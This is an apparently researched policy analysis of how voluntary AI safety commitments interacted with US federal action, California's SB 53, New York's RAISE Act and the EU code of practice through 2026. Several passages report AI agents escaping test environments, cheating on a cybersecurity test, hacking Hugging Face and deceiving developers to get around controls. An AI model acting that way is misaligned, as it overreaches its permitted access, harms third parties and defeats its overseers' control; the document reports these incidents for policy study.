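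Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. This ended the compulsory reporting, the only federal rule of its kind, but left the voluntary commitments in place. The change of president is enough to explain the revocation without appealing to the companies' commitments.

### How well the companies kept their word

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored the 16 signatories on 30 indicators, based on what each had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52 percent, and the highest was OpenAI's 83 percent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero.

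A zero means that outsiders could not check whether a company had kept its promise to protect its model weights. The company may still have protected them and had good reasons to keep its defences confidential. The promise matters a great deal because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. The scores came out only in August 2025, just over two years after the first pledges, so for most of that time legislators had no systematic comparison for judging whether the commitments were working.

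Companies can also withdraw their promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to pause training more capable models if its safeguards had not kept up, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026, less than two and a half years later, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that the world could end up less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on. The argument is reasonable, and it describes the free-rider problem from the deterrence model. The pause commitment was separate from the White House pledges, but it was among the most demanding promises any frontier developer had made. No law had replaced it by the time Anthropic dropped it.

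### The order of June 2, 2026

By the time Trump made his own voluntary arrangement, Congress had more proposed legislation for it to forestall. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced a bill in September 2025 to create a federal programme for evaluating advanced AI systems. A bipartisan House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had come out earlier in the week of Trump's order, as the law firm Pillsbury noted.

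The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use them to decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Agencies had until August 1 to design the scheme, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The order states that this part does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

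Trump had planned to sign a stronger version on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note by the lobbying firm BGR. The measure clearly came out weaker, but Sacks's objection explains this better than anything the companies had promised.

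The voluntary scheme also did not stop the government from using compulsion. According to Thomas, when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reported in July that officials privately admitted that leaving the industry entirely alone was untenable.

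These interventions complicate the deterrence model, in which firms have only a future law to fear. An official who can take a product off the market overnight is a more immediate threat than a bill in committee. A company that has faced such an intervention may want a statute, because it would define when the government can intervene and how the company can appeal.

### From federal proposals to a private standards body

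All three leading developers asked for federal rules that summer. By mid-July their chief executives had each proposed that outsiders test the most powerful models before release, but they disagreed about who should have the final say. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block releases from the day the agency opened. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted a US-led international forum, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry-funded body, like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, with federal oversight.

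Under Hassabis's proposal, described in *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), the leading developers would fund the body, but its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, they could become compulsory for any model distributed in the United States. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepted the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary rules but wanted a precise plan for making them mandatory.

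Critics doubted that FINRA was a good model. FINRA had introduced a "restricted" label to warn investors about high-risk brokerages. Kahn cites a consulting firm's finding that FINRA applied the label to no firms in the first year, although the consultants thought at least 13 qualified. A former head of enforcement at FINRA also said that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to comply.

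The proposal nevertheless attracted support from people who usually oppose regulation. Sacks thought it had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation. This is some of the best evidence in the federal record for the first answer, because an influential opponent of regulation treated self-regulation as a substitute for it. However, it does not show that the proposal changed his mind, since he had already objected to a government scheme two months earlier.

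In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's plan for a similar body that would report to the SEC reached the White House chief of staff for review. The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's own testing centre, resigned after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic.

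In mid-September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body based on Hassabis's idea, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. By one account, the companies turned to a purely private body only after the federal route had stalled. If so, government inaction caused the self-regulation, which is the reverse of the usual story.

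The dates fit this account. The companies published their federal frameworks in June, the Treasury plan went to the White House in July, and no federal body had appeared by September. But Hassabis had always wanted industry to pay and testing to begin voluntarily. He also wanted the body running by the end of the year, much sooner than Congress was likely to create one. So the stalled federal plan probably explains why the companies were prepared to start without a government supervisor, but it doesn't explain why they wanted an industry body.

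Even a private body would probably need an antitrust exemption, which AI companies have asked for. Thomas explains that Congress could grant one in a statute that could also make membership compulsory and the rules binding. Alternatively, the president could use the Defense Production Act, which Biden's 2023 order invoked, to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust liability.

Whether the exemption comes from Congress or the president affects whether self-regulation forestalls a law. If the companies need Congress, legislators can refuse the exemption until the companies accept supervision, so self-regulation would lead to a law. If the president grants the exemption without Congress, the companies get most of the benefit of a statute without having to accept one.

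### What six companies promised in September

Trump and six executives signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on September 29. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces most of the text, in which each company promises to do four things:

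1. Monitor what its models can do and how they behave during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure they do not hack into systems.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
4. Appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee this work and receive the reports.

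The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. None of the four duties requires a company to withhold a dangerous model or tell the government about an accident. Companies may pick their own evaluators and decide whether to publish the findings, and there are no penalties for breaking the agreement (Business Today's *Trump's AI push*). Asked whether the agreement was binding, Trump replied, "I think it's morally binding" (CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*).

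The accord leaves room for a later law, since the signatories accept that it may make sense at some point to codify these steps, which they say they will carry out whether or not anyone requires it. That wording is much weaker than in the 2023 commitments, which were made on the assumption that regulation would come and replace them. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation and reports that Zuckerberg called it "a start".

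The accord also had fewer signatories, with six companies compared with sixteen for the earlier commitments. According to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026), people from Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House gathering but did not sign, although both companies had signed in 2023. Malhotra and colleagues' experiments suggest that officials who noticed the missing companies would have found the accord less persuasive.

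### Whether the Federal Trade Commission could enforce it

The accord's defenders argue that it has more force than it seems. The Cato Institute welcomes it as a flexible form of self-regulation and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can sue businesses that deceive consumers, could punish companies that break their public promises. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, the FTC would have a fairly straightforward case.

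Most of the promises are harder to enforce. A company can call almost any set of controls "robust", and the accord has no rule for who decides. A company could also announce that it was leaving the accord, after which breaking the promises would no longer mislead anyone. The commission usually can't fine a company in a first deception case, so it obtains an order and can seek penalties only if the company breaks the order. The Cato Institute itself asks what would happen to a new developer that never signed, and whether a good audit would protect a company from government action.

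The commission may not want the job either. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told senators in April that it must not become "the general all-purpose AI regulator" (Lima-Strong, 2026, in *Transcript*). Trump had removed its Democratic members, and Thomas notes that presidents can now dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will. To enforce the accord, Ferguson would have to sue companies that Trump had just praised for their "tremendous self-policing". When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

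The commission still has some power. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that a company's liability under consumer protection law extends to the actions of its AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. That liability exists with or without the accord, as does the risk of private lawsuits. Duball reports that OpenAI already faces a class action in California over a cyberattack by its agents. The accord's main legal effect may be to give plaintiffs a written standard to compare a company's conduct with.

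### The agent incidents and the bills in Congress

OpenAI disclosed that attack on July 21, 2026. A group of its agents had broken out of a testing environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Days before the September meeting, OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most advanced models because one had escaped onto the open internet, according to Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump*. By then Anthropic, Google and Meta had also disclosed incidents, and Common Dreams cites a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

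These incidents changed the politics more visibly than any voluntary commitment had. They embarrassed the companies and gave legislators something more concrete than forecasts of catastrophe. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, writing that the hacking had removed any lingering doubt about what agents could do. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they added (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

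| Bill | Main duty on developers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Take part in a federal programme that evaluates AI systems | No floor vote, despite the sponsors' request |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte–Trahan) | Risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports | Under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu–Moran) | Keep the ability to shut systems down, and report incidents within 15 days | In committee |
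| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer–Lawler) | Give the NSA access before release | In committee since November |

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the kill switch bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system, with a penalty of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill probably would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test with a model OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing, and only systems that companies offer to others.

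Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day, but the attack cannot have been its main cause, because the bill grew out of the draft they had published in June. It sets national standards for audits, incident reports and catastrophic risk assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The June order had thus not led the sponsors to abandon legislation or settle for voluntary testing.

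Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler went further with a bill that would make the kind of review in the June order compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, and information about its training and safety tests, before releasing it. The agency would have 30 days to examine the model and could take 30 more. MeriTalk reports that release would generally depend on following the NSA's recommendations, but that a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This suggests that a voluntary scheme can aid legislation, since the sponsors were able to adopt a 30-day review that a president hostile to regulation had already approved.

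Bernie Sanders, who has a bill with Representative Greg Casar, rejected the voluntary approach altogether. He told a Washington audience in September that the future of humanity required binding international rules, CNA reported.

### Why no safety bill passed

Trump's opposition is the strongest explanation. His June order ruled out using the new testing scheme to create licences, and two weeks before the accord he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who decides which bills reach the House floor, also warned against burdensome regulation and preferred voluntary commitments. Both men held these views before the companies signed the accord in September.

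Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the November 3 election, so the lack of House votes in October can't show whether the accord had any effect. In the Senate, one member's objection blocked Mark Warner's bill on the day of the signing, so the block is weak evidence of how the whole chamber would have voted.

But lack of time can't be the whole explanation, because House leaders could move quickly on a subject when they wanted to. By September 17, eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer without reaching the floor, according to Saxena. On September 16, the House passed a bill about who pays for the power supply to data centres by 417 votes to 3. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) adds that Senate Democrats then blocked even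 this bill, which got 57 of the 60 votes that most legislation needs.

A federal safety law before the election would have been very unlikely even if the six companies had refused to sign the accord. The House would still have been in recess or about to enter it, the Senate talks would still have been stalled, and the president would still have opposed new rules. The accord could therefore have forestalled a law only after November, or by making it easier for Trump and Johnson to hold their existing position. The second possibility shouldn't be dismissed, because leaders who refuse to legislate after a series of alarming incidents need something to offer instead.

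There is little sign that the accord made any legislators lose interest in stricter rules. A week after the accord, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for legislation and executive action on catastrophic AI risks, in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Gottheimer and Lawler had announced their bill before the accord and introduced it on November 10. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that on November 19 Trahan published a plan to revise the FRONTIER Act so that it would not override stricter state laws.

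These politicians already favoured regulation, however, so a pledge would be less likely to influence them. Undecided Republicans would be a better test, but they have not had to vote. The election also came between the accord and the last two events, and it gave Democrats good reason to ask for more.

The 2023 commitments had a better chance of delaying a federal law. Biden wanted legislation, the companies had said their commitments would last until regulation arrived, and more than three years later there is still no law. But Congress was divided between the parties, and no comprehensive safety bill came close to passing. The commitments might have delayed serious drafting by a year, for example, but voting records would not show that.

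### The outlook for 2027

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and voters approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). It is hard to know how much of this reflects concern about frontier safety, because the poll combined AI with data centres, and a voter worried about electricity bills may have no opinion on whether the NSA should test new models.

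Under the new majorities, Johnson will no longer control the House floor, but a Senate filibuster or a Trump veto could still block a bill. Even with every Democratic senator in support, a bill would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. If Trump vetoed it and every member voted, an override would need at least 11 Republican senators and, on the present count, 31 House Republicans. Crowell & Moring expect Democrats to press for rules on frontier models but consider the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

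Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their own authority. Lieu, who joins the House leadership in January, wants his kill switch bill to pass before then and is drafting another on testing, audits and disclosure.

The bills of 2027 will be a better test of whether the accord has weakened legislation. The accord's first three duties, on internal controls, internal checks and outside audits, overlap with parts of the FRONTIER Act. If the sponsors keep those parts but drop incident reports, and if compulsory government testing disappears from the other bills, the accord will have become the most that Congress is willing to require. Its effect would still be hard to distinguish from that of a veto threat, because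 sponsors trying to win Trump's signature would probably cut the same provisions first.

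## When voluntary AI rules became law: California, New York and the European Union

While Congress was still debating, California and New York passed laws that require the largest developers to write safety frameworks and follow them. The European Union accepts a similar document as partial evidence that a developer complies with its AI Act. Most of these developers already had frameworks, so voluntary practice did not prevent the laws, and some of their wording even came from it. Voluntary practice may still have limited how much the laws require.

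### California's two bills

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that mainly covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. On September 29, 2025 he signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, which made California the first state with a law specifically about frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The table compares the text of SB 1047 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024), the text of SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), and what leading developers had already done or promised.

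| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | Earlier voluntary practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Write, publish and follow one | The same | Most had published one |
| New models | Signed statement of compliance to the attorney general | Public report summarising risk assessments | Most published similar reports |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No fixed deadline |
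| Whistleblowers | Protection for all employees and some contractors | Protection for staff who handle serious safety risks | No joint promise |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required | Some outside testing, on the developer's terms |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down every copy it controls | Not required | No joint promise |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | A promise not to release, with limits set by each company |
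| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | None |

Leading developers were already doing what the first two duties in SB 53 require. A company can meet the reporting duty with its system card, the document that many developers publish alongside a new model. In the law's opening findings, legislators wrote that major developers "have already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient. This resembles Denicolò's signalling model, in which one firm's restraint shows a government that a rule is affordable.

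SB 53 goes beyond earlier practice mainly by requiring developers to give the state information. Besides reporting incidents, large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risks they have found in the internal use of their models. The White House commitments of 2023 included neither a deadline for reporting incidents nor any protection for employees who raise concerns.

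SB 53 omits the duties that would have restrained developers most. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. SB 53 does not require this, but it does make a developer liable for breaking its own framework. A company that writes the Seoul promise into its framework therefore has to keep it, at least until it changes the framework.

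The penalties are also much smaller. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Under SB 53 the limit is $1 million, whatever the model cost. Legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. Its original draft set a maximum penalty of $10 million for the worst events, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Legislators also removed outside audits that would have begun in 2030, which left a system closer to "trust" than "verify", as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* put it.

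In his veto message, quoted in IAPP's *Last-minute legislative decisions shape California's AI, privacy regimes*, Newsom objected that SB 1047 applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large model performed them. He did not argue that voluntary commitments were enough. SB 53 also selects models by the computing used to train them, regardless of what people use them for. Newsom signed that bill, so SB 1047's stringency probably mattered more to him than its method of selection. Fierce industry opposition preceded the veto and explains it more directly than self-regulation does. Company frameworks may have mattered afterwards, by giving legislators a compromise that the largest developers could hardly call unworkable.

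The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed one effect of SB 53's narrower scope. Under that law, an incident generally counts only if somebody dies or is injured, or if a catastrophic risk materialises, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. An incident also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An attack that injures nobody might therefore not be reportable. SB 1047 also counted any behaviour that no user had requested, if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, so it would have been more likely to cover the attack.

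OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 that August, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to get past other organisations' security. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that by October Newsom had signed two more AI safety bills and ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents. So California was again considering a shutdown requirement two years after Newsom vetoed one.

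In November, California's attorney general took the state's most serious action over the attack by suing OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. These claims rest on older law, and California could have brought them without any AI statute.

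### New York copies California and adds an office

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the amendments addressed this by aligning the law with California's.

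The final version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's finding about voluntary frameworks almost word for word and uses the same thresholds. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, while California requires them only to describe how they approach it. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* gives the original maximum penalties as $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The final version cut these to $1 million and $3 million.

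In other ways New York is stricter than California. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, as in SB 1047. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, and large developers will pay its costs and tell it who owns them. The office can add reporting and publication duties, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This power may prove important, judging by the nuclear and brokerage industries, which also had permanent regulators.

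### How the European Union uses company frameworks

European legislators considered relying on self-regulation and largely decided against it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before any developer had published a safety framework. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy suggested governing general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, through codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties. The final act, adopted in 2024, instead imposed binding duties on developers of these models. Those with the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks (risks of large-scale harm) and report serious incidents.

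The act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which thirteen independent experts drafted with comments from companies and civil society. Signing it is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can show they comply with the act by following the code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods would give them.

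The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the company framework into a procedure. A developer divides each systemic risk into tiers, decides how much risk is acceptable, and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. It also estimates when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. Before putting a model on the market, it must identify and analyse the risks and judge whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. The developer gives the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of its confirmation and reviews the framework at least once a year.

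Much of this would have been familiar to developers. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample framework that draws mainly on the code and, to a lesser extent, on elements common to companies' existing policies. But unlike those policies and the American laws, the code requires the framework to be at least "state-of-the-art", so a developer could follow its own framework perfectly and still fall short. Following the code also does not conclusively prove that a developer complies with the act.

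The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

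The act binds Meta whether or not it signs the code, so Meta has less bargaining power than Malhotra and colleagues' experiments implied a hold-out would have. The Commission therefore had less need to weaken the code to get every signature, though it still wanted enough companies to sign to make the code useful.

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information and access to models, require safeguards, and restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Access can include a model's source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers only if those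 discussions fail, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains.

OpenAI and Anthropic have faced scrutiny from the Commission despite signing the code. In October the Commission asked both companies for information about agents that had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. It had received their replies by November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On December 4 Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

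Any case may depend on whether the act covers models that a company is still testing. Some lawyers say it applies only to models on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the lawyers are right, the act may not cover testing, when the most dangerous behaviour of 2026 occurred.

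### A floor for laggards or a ceiling on the law

Supporters of codification argue that existing practice makes a law possible, and that the law then binds companies that would otherwise do less. California's experience supports the first claim fairly well. A bill with many new duties failed there, and a year later one built largely on existing practice became law. The second claim is also plausible, since a large developer can no longer decline to publish a framework. But the duty covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a new developer with billions in investment and few sales could escape it.

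The less favourable reading is that such laws fix regulation at the level the industry chose. The table partly supports this, because SB 53 kept what companies were already doing and dropped most of what would have cost them more. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the result "foundational but limited". But the law does not exactly match the industry's level, since its reporting and whistleblower duties go further than the industry had, and its lack of any ban on releasing dangerous models falls short of what companies promised in Seoul.

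Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less, as social media platforms did when audits under the EU's disinformation code approached. SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rule would not have stopped Anthropic from abandoning its promise to pause training, because Anthropic did so openly and gave reasons. The European code handles this better because a company that weakens its framework must still show that the new version is state of the art and keeps risks acceptable.

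Neither reading proves that the frameworks changed how strict the laws are. The companies made much the same promises everywhere, yet the EU passed the strictest law, California a milder one and Congress none. Those promises could still have weakened all the laws, including Europe's, by making a good company framework the obvious thing for lawmakers to require instead of a licence.

### Whether a weak law can be as bad as none

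The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks a weak law can do as much harm as no law. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argue in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* that a disclosure law can "legitimize the AI industry's behavior" and let business continue as usual. They compare it with facial recognition, where technology companies began to say they supported regulation in 2019, as campaigners called for bans on police use. Washington state then passed a law, with Microsoft's support, that provided for optional audits instead of the ban many campaigners wanted.

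Brennan and colleagues, responding to Amodei's call for a federal transparency standard, agree that disclosure is necessary. Their main fear is a federal law that requires only disclosure and stops states from requiring more. A columnist similarly complains in the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* that AI companies welcome regulation as long as they have designed it.

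The best reply is that disclosure can make stronger regulation easier to obtain. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to build the evidence that later regulation will need. Transformer adds that published safety policies could help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care. That would make it easier to sue a company that ignored its own policy or fell well short of its competitors' policies.

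Under the deterrence model, a disclosure law lowers the cost of campaigning for a stricter law if it makes evidence public. If it instead persuades donors and journalists that the problem is solved, it raises that cost, and AI Now is right.

SB 53 may not make enough information public to have the better effect. Incident reports, employees' reports and assessments of internal use are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the public will get anonymized yearly summaries of the incident and employee reports. Companies may also redact trade secrets and security details from their frameworks. Regulators will learn much more than campaigners, who will still depend on leaks and whatever companies choose to publish.

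Still, the record since SB 53 counts against the claim that a weak law is generally as bad as none. SB 53 did not stop New York from demanding faster reports or California from passing further laws, and after the July attack even OpenAI asked for more. It prevents Californian cities from making their own rules on how developers manage catastrophic risk, but it does not restrict other states. AI Now's warning applies much more strongly to a federal law that overrides state laws, because state legislators could not then correct its weaknesses.

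### Federal override as the rival strategy

Besides trying to satisfy the people who want state laws, an industry that dislikes those laws can ask the federal government to override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the US Chamber of Commerce supported in a letter on behalf of hundreds of businesses. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months later and presented it as a model for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework.

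President Trump tried another method on December 11, 2025, by issuing an executive order. It told agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" and threatened states with the loss of some federal broadband money, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the agencies would have to win in court or persuade states to give way. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

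The order may nevertheless have made state laws more alike. Aligning the RAISE Act with California's law weakened the complaint that developers face fifty conflicting sets of rules, but the act lost most of its original penalties in the process. It is hard to say how much the threat of override contributed, because Hochul cited a lack of specificity as her reason for the changes and industry had been lobbying her anyway.

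On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic, a frontier developer, had written and been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the override clause was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite the clause. The new wording will determine whether the bill would override SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

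Voluntary commitments have played only a small part in the case for overriding state laws. Trump's order relied on the burden of inconsistent state rules, an argument that does not depend on companies having promised anything. The clearest link is a proposal OpenAI sent to the White House in March 2025, which offered voluntary cooperation with the federal government on safety in return for relief from state laws. Self-regulation would then have replaced state law without a federal statute. Gavoor's plan also allows for an override, but only after Congress has codified the industry's rules.

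Legislators seem to want more than promises in exchange for overriding state laws. The moratorium included no safety rules to replace the ones states would lose, and only one senator voted to keep it. The two main override proposals of 2026, Anthropic's draft and the bill by Obernolte and Trahan, both included binding duties for developers. Voluntary frameworks could still influence such a bargain, because a developer that already publishes one gives up little by accepting a federal duty to do so and would benefit greatly if that duty replaced stricter state laws.

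## Disagreement among AI companies and their staff, and what regulators did with it

Frontier developers publicly took different sides on the laws in California and Europe, and by 2026 some of their own researchers were contradicting them. These disagreements may give legislators new facts, expert witnesses, or wording for a clause, but sometimes they produce only publicity.

### Company positions on three sets of rules

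On August 21, 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic sent conflicting letters about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, that it could drive engineers and companies out of the state and that Congress should handle the subject. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote to Newsom that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", although he was not certain of this.

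In July, Anthropic had asked legislators to drop a planned state agency for frontier models and to restrict lawsuits over dangers that had not yet caused harm. Wiener accepted much of this in August. Company dissent therefore changed the bill, but the changes reduced the state's powers, and Newsom vetoed it anyway.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | EU code of practice (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
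| Anthropic | Cautious support after amendments | Endorsed it before it passed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Wanted other agreements to count as compliance | Signed |
| Google | Objected | No public endorsement | Signed, but warned that it could slow AI in Europe |
| Meta | Opposed, partly to protect openly released models | Called it a positive step after Newsom signed it | Refused to sign |

OpenAI's position on SB 53 is the most relevant to whether self-regulation forestalls government regulation. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. A voluntary agreement made elsewhere would then have replaced a state requirement. The final law has only a narrow provision of this kind, under which California can accept federal incident reporting in place of its own.

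Legislators seem to have made little direct use of these disagreements. When OpenAI objected to SB 1047 on national security grounds, Wiener replied by citing support for the bill from two former defence officials, not from a rival developer. Senator Ted Cruz came closer in September 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned. According to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*, Cruz recalled that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had once put the odds of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Cruz used a statement by the head of one developer to support a former employee of two others, which is a useful check, although it did not set one company's policy against another's.

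### Rival political spending

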